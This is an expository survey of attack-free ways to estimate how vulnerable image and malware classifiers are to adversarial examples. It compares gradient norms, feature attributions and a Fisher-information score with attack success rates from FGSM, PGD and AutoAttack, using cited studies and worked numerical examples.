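# Estimating adversarial risk without attacks, from feature attributions and gradient size

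## Attack success rates, gradients and attributions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image recognition, the alteration can be a pattern so faint that a person sees the same photograph while the classifier names a different object. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced such an image for GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with changes no bigger than the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store. They also trained a very simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the altered ones, whose pixels were changed by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

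Researchers measure how vulnerable a model is by attacking it and counting how often it fails. That can be slow, and the result depends on the attack. Some methods instead try to estimate vulnerability with an attack-free score, which involves no search for adversarial examples. They use the input gradient, which measures how steeply the model's output changes when a feature of the input changes, and feature attributions, which divide the credit for one prediction among the features. A feature is one entry of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the length of a web address.

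### What a success rate counts

A claim about robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker the claim applies to. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the only error of interest may be classifying a malicious program as benign.

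An attacker's capabilities are usually expressed as a budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many features changed. These budgets suit images but fit malware less well, because a malware author can rewrite as much of a file as they like, provided the program still does its damage. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can often only send inputs and see the outputs.

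Under a given threat model, x′ is an adversarial example for an input x if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the attack makes the classifier get wrong, and evaluators usually attack only the inputs that the classifier got right to begin with. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. The two sound like complements. In general they are not, because a model also makes mistakes on its own. Take 100 test inputs and two models:

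| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before any attack | 90 | 60 |
| Of these, wrong after the attack | 45 | 18 |
| Still right | 45 | 42 |
| Attack success rate | 45/90 = 50% | 18/60 = 30% |
| Robust accuracy | 45/100 = 45% | 42/100 = 42% |

Model B loses a smaller share of its correct answers, and Model A still gives more correct answers. An evaluator who reads only success rates will prefer B, and one who reads only robust accuracy will prefer A. The link between the two is

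robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

where clean accuracy is the accuracy before any attack. The two rates add up to 100% only if the model makes no mistakes of its own, or if the attack defeats it completely.

Some papers count successes differently. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) divides successes by trials and counts any changed prediction as a success, whether or not the original prediction was right. Suppose the attack on Model A also changes the predicted class of 8 of the 10 inputs that the model already got wrong. The success rate is then 53 out of 100 instead of 45 out of 90. So two papers that both compare an attack-free score with "attack success" may be comparing it with different quantities.

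The gap is large in real models too. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 90.9% and a robust accuracy of 4.8%. Adversarial training, which fits the model to attacked inputs, gave 80.5% and 54.3%. These figures imply attack success rates of about 95% and 33%.

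All these numbers depend on the attack that produced them. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the usual evaluation cannot distinguish the two. A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the true vulnerability. It also applies to only one perturbation budget, ε. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy when ε is 0 and falls as ε grows, and the ranking of models can change along the way. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the value that a public leaderboard uses, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm.

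### One-step and iterated attacks

Many white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓL lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to each feature. FGSM moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. One step can be enough because many small changes add up. In a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn, so 10,000 features with weights averaging 0.01 and an ε of 0.01 give a shift of 1. For logistic regression, no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget raises the loss more, but for a deep network FGSM only approximates the worst change.

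Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π pulls the point back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. FGSM is the one-step case. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation, partly because of gradient masking, in which gradients are tiny or uninformative even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

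### Why evaluators want a cheaper estimate

PGD with 20 steps needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes through the model for every input and every restart. AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that serves as a common benchmark, needs far more. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 passes per image, or as many as 75 million for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) estimates that AutoAttack takes about 100 times as much computation as 20-step PGD. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein, who built AutoAttack, call its computational demands relatively low, which may well be true compared with the labour of tuning a new attack by hand for every new defence.

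Researchers who lack the hardware for full attack evaluations run smaller ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports robustness on a fixed quarter of the test images, using 40 attack steps instead of 100, and acknowledges that the shorter attack misses some borderline images.

Whoever runs an attack must also choose the step size, the number of steps, the loss and the starting points, and Carlini and colleagues warn that different choices can change the success rate by an order of magnitude. Among other checks, they recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed. White-box attacks on standard image sets generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues also cite cases that needed a million.

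Access can be the harder obstacle. An outside auditor may have only the model's answers, without its gradients, and Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for black-box attacks to use more than 100,000 queries. An auditor can't run that many on a paid service with a query limit.

An attack-free score would avoid much of this. *ROBY* (2020), for instance, scores a model by how far apart it places its classes and how tightly it groups each one. It needs only the model and the original samples, and it runs much faster than a PGD evaluation. The compute needed for a score built from gradients and attributions depends on the attribution method.

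### From the input gradient to attributions

Let f(x) be the score that a model gives to the class it predicts. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

one for each feature. If gᵢ is 4, raising feature i by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04. Attacks mostly use the gradient of the loss, while explanations mostly use the gradient of the predicted class's score, as Bhusal and colleagues do. The difference is easy to overlook. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a model that is almost certain of the right answer has a loss gradient near zero even where the score itself is steep.

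A feature attribution is a number for each feature that states its contribution to one prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The simplest method is Gradient×Input:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, Gradient×Input is the weight times the feature's value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In a deep network, it is what the feature would have contributed if the slope at x had held all the way from zero. It fails where the output goes flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so Gradient×Input assigns an attribution of 0 to the function's only feature.

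Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The attribution is the feature's distance from its baseline times the average slope between the two points. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the distance and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations replaces the integral. PGD with as many steps takes about the same amount of computation, so a score that contains Integrated Gradients saves nothing compared with 20-step PGD, though it still saves a good deal compared with AutoAttack.

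SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, write it in this form:

aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, m is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. If the features are revealed one at a time, a feature's attribution is the average change in the expected output when it is revealed, taken over every possible order. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software generally has to approximate the sum. Defining v also requires choosing whether the hidden features take reference values or values that typically go with the revealed ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*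 that the two options agree only if the features are independent.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs nothing but the model's answers. It makes many variants z of the input, typically by switching features off, collects the model's output f(z) for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit picks the weights w₀, w₁, …, wₘ that minimise

Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ ]²

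where the outer sum runs over the variants, zᵢ is 1 if the variant keeps feature i and 0 if it does not, and π(z) gives more weight to variants close to the original. Practical versions add a penalty that keeps the number of features in the explanation small. The attribution is wᵢ, roughly the amount by which the output drops nearby when feature i goes. What counts as "nearby" is up to the user.

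A toy function shows how far these methods can part. Let the output be the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0):

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient×Input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP, hidden features set to 0 | ½ | ½ |
| LIME, all four on/off variants, equal weights | ½ | ½ |

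Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function to contrast Integrated Gradients with Shapley values, consider it somewhat subjective which answer to prefer. For estimating vulnerability, the better answer depends on the threat model. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can lower the output only by changing feature 1, since feature 2 must fall by more than 2 before the output changes. An attacker who can delete one feature can reduce the output to 0 by deleting either one, so the even split is the better guide in that case.

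Disagreement of this kind is common in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. A vulnerability score that works with SHAP may well fail with LIME.

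### Completeness

Integrated Gradients and SHAP share a property that the other methods lack in general. Their attributions, plus a base value, add up to the output:

f(x) = base value + Σ aᵢ

This property is called completeness, or efficiency. For Integrated Gradients with a single baseline, the base value is the output at that baseline. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives the version for random baselines, where the base value is the mean output over all of them. For SHAP, the base value is the expected output before any feature is revealed. Suppose a spam filter gives a message 0.9 and its base value is 0.2. The attributions must then total 0.7, perhaps +0.5 for a link, +0.3 for urgent wording and −0.1 for a familiar sender. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution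 their meaning, because each number is then an amount of output. Without completeness, it might be only a rank. Gradient×Input violates completeness in the flat example, where its attributions total 0 but the difference in output is 1. The LIME fit in the table also violates it. Its constant term is −¼, so it puts the output at ¾ when the true value is 1.

Completeness is of limited use for evaluating robustness because it accounts for the distance between the output and the base value, whereas an attack starts from the current output. In the flat example, the feature has an attribution of 1 at x = 2, but no change smaller than 1 moves the output. Attributions can also understate risk. A black pixel under an all-black baseline has xᵢ = bᵢ, so Integrated Gradients gives it exactly zero however steep the slope, even though an attacker can brighten it. Computing attributions exactly doesn't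 prevent such errors, at least for SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues point to classifiers for which exact SHAP scores rank features with no influence on a prediction above those with the most influence.

Attributions and gradients fail in different cases, so it makes sense to try combining them. A product score multiplies each feature's absolute attribution by its absolute gradient and sums the results, Σ |aᵢ| · |gᵢ|, so a feature counts only if it contributes to the prediction and the output changes steeply with it. With absolute values, the attributions lose completeness (the spam filter's would now total 0.9), and the black pixel still adds nothing to the score.

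### Four questions a score may answer

Papers propose vulnerability scores for different purposes. The most modest is to find which feature of a given input is exposed. This only requires comparing features within one prediction, and anyone can test the result by changing that feature and observing the output.

To compare how easily different inputs to the same model can be attacked, we need each input's margin as well as its gradient. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its closest rival. If the margin is 10 and an attack can reduce it by 5 per unit of change, the attacker has to change the input by about 2 units. If the margin is 0.5 and the attack can reduce it by 1 per unit, half a unit is enough, even though the gradient is smaller. The natural test of a risk score is its rank correlation, across inputs, with the smallest change that lets a strong attack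 succeed.

Telling which of several models is weaker is harder, because gradients and attributions depend on the scale of a model's output. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw class scores by ten makes its gradients, attributions and margins on those scores ten times larger, but doesn't change the class it assigns to any input. A risk score that isn't adjusted for scale would rate the rescaled classifier as far more fragile. *ROBY* claims that its ordering of networks matches their attack success rates. Even a correct ordering holds only for one budget and one way of counting, as Models A and B show.

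The most ambitious aim is to predict the attack success rate itself, as a percentage, for a stated threat model and perturbation budget ε. Success rate varies with ε, so a score that doesn't depend on ε gives only one number per model when the target is a curve. Good rank correlation does not help much either, because a score that only ranks models cannot distinguish three models with success rates of 5%, 6% and 7% from three with rates of 20%, 60% and 95%.

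### Detectors and measures of explanation stability

Detectors are easy to confuse with attack-free scores because they may also use gradients or attributions. A detector checks whether an incoming input has been tampered with, so that the classifier can refuse to answer. For models that refuse inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve showing how much clean accuracy the model loses at each rejection threshold. An attack-free score is an estimate made from the model and clean inputs before any attack, and it does not block inputs.

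Other work measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes. An attacker can target the explanation alone, and Sarpong and Commey describe manipulations that produce almost any attribution map with a negligible change to the prediction. Attack success rates do not count these manipulations, because the classifier's answer stays the same. The stability of explanations without an attack is a separate property, and the result depends on how it is measured. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made saliency maps more stable under random input noise but less stable relative to changes in the model's output. On CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 54.3%, instability relative to output changes rose slightly for the gradient maps, from 2.33 to 2.55.

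## Input-gradient size as a predictor of vulnerability

The simplest score that doesn't require an attack is the size of the input gradient. A large gradient means the model's output changes steeply near the input, so a small change to the input may change the predicted class. How well the score predicts vulnerability depends on which gradient we take, which norm we measure it in, and how far from the input the slope stays about the same.

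### The first-order estimate

Suppose an attacker changes each feature by a small amount δᵢ. The loss then becomes roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as the budget allows. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every feature may move by ε, so the best move is the FGSM step, and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker has a total of ε to spend and spends it all on the steepest feature. For any ℓp budget, the rule is

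largest rise in the loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. For a model with three features, a loss gradient of (3, −4, 0) and an ε of 0.1, the estimates are:

| Budget | Attacker's best move | Norm of the gradient | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Move every feature by ε | ℓ1 (sum of absolute values) | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | Move along the gradient | ℓ2 (length) | 0.5 |
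| ℓ1 | Move only the steepest feature | ℓ∞ (largest absolute value) | 0.4 |

Measuring gradient size in the wrong norm can reverse a comparison of vulnerability. A gradient of (6, 0, 0, 0) is larger than (2, 2, 2, 2) in the ℓ2 norm, but an ℓ∞ attacker gains more from the second, because its absolute values add up to 8 instead of 6.

A rise in the loss isn't yet an error. For that we need the margin M, the predicted class's lead over its closest rival. By the same argument, an attacker can reduce the margin by about ε · ‖∇ₓM‖_q, and the prediction changes when the margin reaches zero. This happens at

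distance to the decision boundary ≈ M(x) / ‖∇ₓM(x)‖_q

When there are several rival classes, the distance has to be estimated for each one, since the rival closest in score may not be the easiest to reach. A rival 1 point behind, with a margin gradient of norm 2, is at an estimated distance of 0.5, while one 3 points behind, with a norm of 12, is at 0.25.

We can also use the distance estimates to estimate an attack's success rate. An attack with budget ε should succeed on every input whose estimated distance is below ε, so the estimated success rate is the fraction of correctly classified inputs below that threshold. We can compute this for any ε. The norm of the loss gradient isn't enough by itself, because we would also need to know how much the loss can rise for each input before its class changes.

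### When the slope changes

If the margin is a linear function of the input, the distance estimate is exact for a budget of any size, provided the features have no upper or lower limits. Networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear, so the estimate is exact as long as the attacker can reach the boundary without leaving the piece that contains x. In other networks, it is exact only in the limit of very small changes. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove the rule for the loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They make the same reservation and add that the neglected terms may dominate for larger changes.

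Some one-feature examples show what curvature can do. Here t is the change to the feature:

| Margin after a change of t | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − t − 2t² | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − t + t²/2 | 1 | No boundary at any distance |
| 1 − 4t² | Infinite | 0.5 |

The first three functions have the same margin and the same gradient at the input, so no score that uses only those two numbers can distinguish them. The last function has zero gradient at the input, and the estimate misses a nearby boundary.

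The formula also assumes that the attacker can move in any direction. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricts image attacks to a subspace of the inputs and varies the subspace's dimension. To first order, only the part of the gradient inside the subspace helps such an attacker, so the full gradient norm overstates the risk.

### Rescaled logits

The norm of the loss gradient has a more basic problem, which appears even in a linear model. Take a binary logistic model and an input that it classifies correctly with a margin of 1, and let the margin gradient have a norm of 3. The loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), so the chain rule gives

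‖∇ₓL‖ = ‖∇ₓM‖ / (1 + e^M) = 3 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.81

Multiplying the model's logits, its raw class scores, by 10 changes neither the predicted class of any input nor its distance from the decision boundary. But the norm of the loss gradient falls to 30 / (1 + e¹⁰), about 0.0014.

| | Logits × 0.1 | Original | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Norm of the margin gradient | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
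| Distance to the boundary | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Norm of the loss gradient, correct input | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.0014 |
| Norm of the loss gradient, equally wrong input | 0.16 | 2.2 | 30 |

A score based on the margin gradient alone would make the rescaled model look ten times as fragile, and one based on the loss gradient would make it look almost 600 times as robust. The last row shows a misclassified input, where the true class trails by 1 and the loss gradient grows with the logits. If 90% of the test inputs resemble the correctly classified one and 10% resemble the misclassified one, the average norm over the correct inputs falls sharply, but the average over all inputs rises from 0.95 to 3.0. An evaluator can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same rescaling depending on whether the average includes misclassified inputs.

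Dividing the margin by the gradient avoids this problem because the factor of 10 cancels. Curvature can still make the resulting estimate inaccurate, though even here the loss is more fragile. Moving the original input by 1/3 takes it exactly to the boundary, which matches the distance estimate. The loss rises by 0.38 over that distance, but the first-order estimate of the rise is only 0.27.

Logits also grow in ordinary training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that rescaling all the weights changes the cross-entropy but not the decisions. In their experiments, the cross-entropy on the test images began to rise around the 40th pass through the training data, while the classification error was still falling. They warn against treating a rise in the loss as a drop in accuracy.

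### Gradient norms and image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues asked why image classifiers have large gradients, and their explanation starts with the random weights a network has before training. Programmers usually choose these so that a typical weight of a neuron with d inputs is about 1/√d in size, which keeps the signal at a similar strength from layer to layer. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all d inputs at once, by up to ε each, so the effects add up to about ε · d · 1/√d = ε√d.

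This corrects the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the output shift grows in proportion to the number of features. In the earlier example, 10,000 features gave a shift of 1, so 40,000 features with the same weights would give a shift of 4. But the usual initialisation would reduce the weights from 0.01 to 0.005, and the shift would then be only 2.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for a broad class of ReLU networks at initialisation, however the layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and training breaks its assumption that the weights are independent. So they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs without adding information, and trained a similar network at each size. After training,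 the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to PGD. Clean accuracy hardly depended on image size. Stronger adversarial training reduced the gradient's growth with image size and eventually removed it.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the gradient norm more directly by training many convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The training methods included gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and adversarial training with 7-step PGD, each at several strengths. For every network, they measured the average loss-gradient norm and the share of inputs whose predicted class PGD could change. When they plotted these two measures against each other, the networks fell close to a single curve, whichever training method had been used. They conclude that much of adversarial vulnerability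 is a first-order effect.

This is the best evidence in favour of the gradient norm, but the conditions favoured it. All the networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a loss, so differences in scale were less likely to distort the comparison. The attack could change a pixel by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255. Evaluations on CIFAR-10 often allow 8 steps, and the slope is much less likely to stay constant over a distance six times as long.

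In the experiments, gradient norms were much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap widened as training went on. A score computed on the training data would therefore make a network look safer than it is.

### Comparisons across learning algorithms

Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested gradient size on a wider range of models in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018, accepted for USENIX 2019). Their metric S is the dual norm of the loss gradient, averaged over the test inputs. They used five learning algorithms: linear support vector machines, support vector machines with a curved boundary, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks. For each, they trained one model with strong regularisation, which keeps the learned function simple, and one with weak regularisation.

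The first task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. White-box attackers changed the images within an ℓ2 budget, and Demontis and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with different splits of the data. For every learning algorithm, the strongly regularised model had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack than the weakly regularised one. They report p-values below 0.01 for the difference in errors. Their two-sided binomial test would give a p-value of about 0.02 if the weakly regularised model had done worse in nine of the ten runs, so it must have done worse in all ten.

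The pattern didn't hold across learning algorithms. The weakly regularised logistic model had the largest S but wasn't the most vulnerable. Demontis and colleagues conclude that S can be used to compare only models trained with the same algorithm. The logistic example above suggests that this is partly because different algorithms produce outputs on different scales and S doesn't account for the margin.

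The second task was Android malware detection with DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps. Each feature records whether an app has some property, such as a permission or a suspicious web address. The detectors used 5,000 of these features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps but could not remove any, because that might break the malware. Demontis and colleagues measured how many malicious apps passed as legitimate when each detector's threshold was set to allow 0.5% false alarms. The weakly regularised models again did worse under every algorithm.

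Here the dual-norm formula estimates the size of the effect poorly. The budget is an ℓ1 norm, so the formula multiplies ε by the largest derivative, but an attacker can add each permission only once. If the three most useful features have derivatives of 2, 1 and 0.5, the formula gives 3 × 2 = 6 for a budget of three additions, while the actual first-order gain is 3.5. The largest derivative might also belong to a feature that the app already has. Demontis and colleagues leave such limits out of the derivation, though they apply them in their attacks.

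Their evidence on gradient size consists of plots and these paired comparisons. The Pearson and Kendall correlations in the paper concern another quantity, gradient alignment, which matters when an attacker designs the attack on a substitute model and then tries it on the real one. For an ℓ2 budget, the first-order rise in the real model's loss is

ε · R · S

where R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients and S here is the size of the real model's gradient at that input. A white-box attacker has R = 1. Alignment correlated significantly with how well attacks transferred, and measuring it requires no attack. But an auditor who wants to know R has to guess which substitute the attacker will use.

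### Penalising the gradient during training

If large gradients make a model vulnerable, a developer can try to train them away by minimising the loss plus a multiple of ‖∇ₓL‖. To first order, that is the loss after an attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, did this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, on ordinary images with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on images attacked with 3-step PGD. Both runs began from a network that had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way. AutoAttack then gave the following robust accuracies, with ε as the ℓ∞ budget:

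| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation per batch, without training on any attacked images. The results at 4/255 imply attack success rates of about 34% for the gradient penalty and 27% for adversarial training. The gap in robust accuracy grows from 0.4 to 4.5 points as the attack budget increases, as one would expect if the slope at the input predicts the effect of larger changes less accurately. Part of the growth may also be due to adversarial training using a budget of 4/255 throughout.

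Earlier attempts on ImageNet had done much worse, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. They replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with GELU units, which bend gradually where ReLU has a sharp corner. Under the gradient penalty, the change raised robust accuracy from 6.8% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 16.9% to 60.3%. Under adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy only from 31.6% to 32.6%.

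A gradient penalty is hard to optimise in a ReLU network because the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. To reduce the gradient norm, the optimiser uses the derivative of the gradient with respect to the weights, which contains no information about these jumps. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had nevertheless found that a gradient penalty matched adversarial training in small ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Their attacks used about a third of the ImageNet budget, so a weaker penalty may have been enough. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say that the penalty did not work in the ReLU network at the strength they needed. They also found that the wrong optimiser or too high an initial learning rate could make training collapse even with smooth activations.

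### Why a good penalty may be a poor ranking

The ImageNet result shows that reducing the gradient norm during training can make a model more robust. During training, the penalty works together with the classification loss on a fixed architecture, and the optimiser happened to find solutions that also resist attacks. The result doesn't establish that the norm can rank models other people have trained, because a model can have a small norm for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the norm on correct inputs far more than any penalty does, without protecting any of them.

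Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide a counterexample themselves. They compared the adversarially trained Swin with their best gradient-penalty model, which had a robust accuracy of about 52.5%. The adversarially trained model's robust accuracy was 3.6 points higher, but its gradient entries were slightly larger on average, so ranking the two models by average gradient size would have put them in the wrong order. The adversarially trained model also had sparser gradients, with more entries very close to zero.

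Their measurements of six public models show where the norm does work:

| Model | Training | Average ℓ1 norm | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 3,013 | 0% |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 3,892 | 0% |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 2,408 | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 56.8 | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37.4 | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 33.7 | 59.6% |

The norm easily separates the ordinary models from the three adversarially trained ones, and it ranks those three correctly, though three models are a small sample. Among the ordinary models, the norm differs by more than half, but robust accuracy is the same. Multiplied by 4/255, their gradient norms imply first-order loss increases of at least 38, and an increase of a few units is usually enough to change a prediction. A model with a norm of 3,892 can't have lower robust accuracy than one with a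 norm of 2,408 if attacks already succeed against both on every image.

The norm may also help identify vulnerable images within a model, though the same measurements may overstate how well. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, it averages 11.0 over the images that survive a 10-step PGD attack and 75.9 over those that don't. The second group must include images that the model misclassified before any attack, because otherwise these figures would not produce the overall average of 37.4. That group makes up 41% of all images, including about 23% that were already misclassified. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that this model's gradients are mostly large on misclassified images, so the contrast among correctly classified images may be much weaker. A threshold also doesn't carry over from one model to another, since the few images that survive the attack in the ordinary Swin-B have an average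 norm of 546.

The direction of the gradient also matters. In the robust models, the gradient is strong along the edges of objects, whereas in ordinary models it tends to be strong in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another model to align its class-score gradients with image edges, without penalising their size, and it reached a robust accuracy of 35.0%. Yet edge alignment doesn't rank models by robustness either. The researchers correlated the edges in the images with each model's saliency maps, which show the size of the class-score gradient at every pixel. The edge-trained model had the highest average correlation, 0.61. The gradient-penalty and adversarially trained models both had 0.56, although they were much more robust than the edge-trained model and differed from each other by 4.5 points in robust accuracy.

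### The Fisher-information score

The loss gradient depends on the correct label and on one class at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose a score that uses the gradients of all classes and needs no label. It measures how much a small change to the input can alter the model's whole list of class probabilities. For the difference between the old and the new probabilities, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two lists are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small change δ,

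KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ F(x) δ

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input:

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ · (∇ₓ log pₖ)(∇ₓ log pₖ)ᵀ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The score is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, ‖F(x)‖₂. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can produce a divergence of at most about ½ε²‖F(x)‖₂, by moving along the matching eigenvector.

The link to ordinary gradients runs through the Jacobian J, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every feature. Zhang and colleagues show that

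F(x) = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

This is the covariance of the logits' gradients, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. If all the logits rise by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so a slope shared by all the logits rightly has no effect on F. Therefore ‖F(x)‖₂ is at most 2 · maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) · ‖J‖₂². The factor of 2 appears in the appendix but not in the main text, and a two-class model shows that it is necessary.

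With two classes, the score reduces to p(1 − p) · ‖∇ₓM‖₂², so we can apply it to the logistic example. The original model, with a margin of 1 and a margin-gradient norm of 3, scores 1.77. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the score by a factor of 43, to 0.041, but leaves the distance to the boundary at 1/3. Zhang and colleagues present the weighting by probability as an advantage, because a confident prediction then counts as a sign of a stable region. This is an advantage only if the model's confidence reflects the input's distance from the boundary, and an overconfident model will look more robust than it is.

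#### Computing the score

For a colour image with 224 pixels per side, F has about 150,000 rows and as many columns, and Zhang and colleagues never build it. The matrix is a sum of one term per class, so for K classes its non-zero eigenvalues are also those of a small K × K matrix made from the K class gradients. A computer can find the largest eigenvalue directly when there are few classes, or by power iteration when there are more. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector settles into the dominant direction. A third option is to try many random vectors and keep the largest result.

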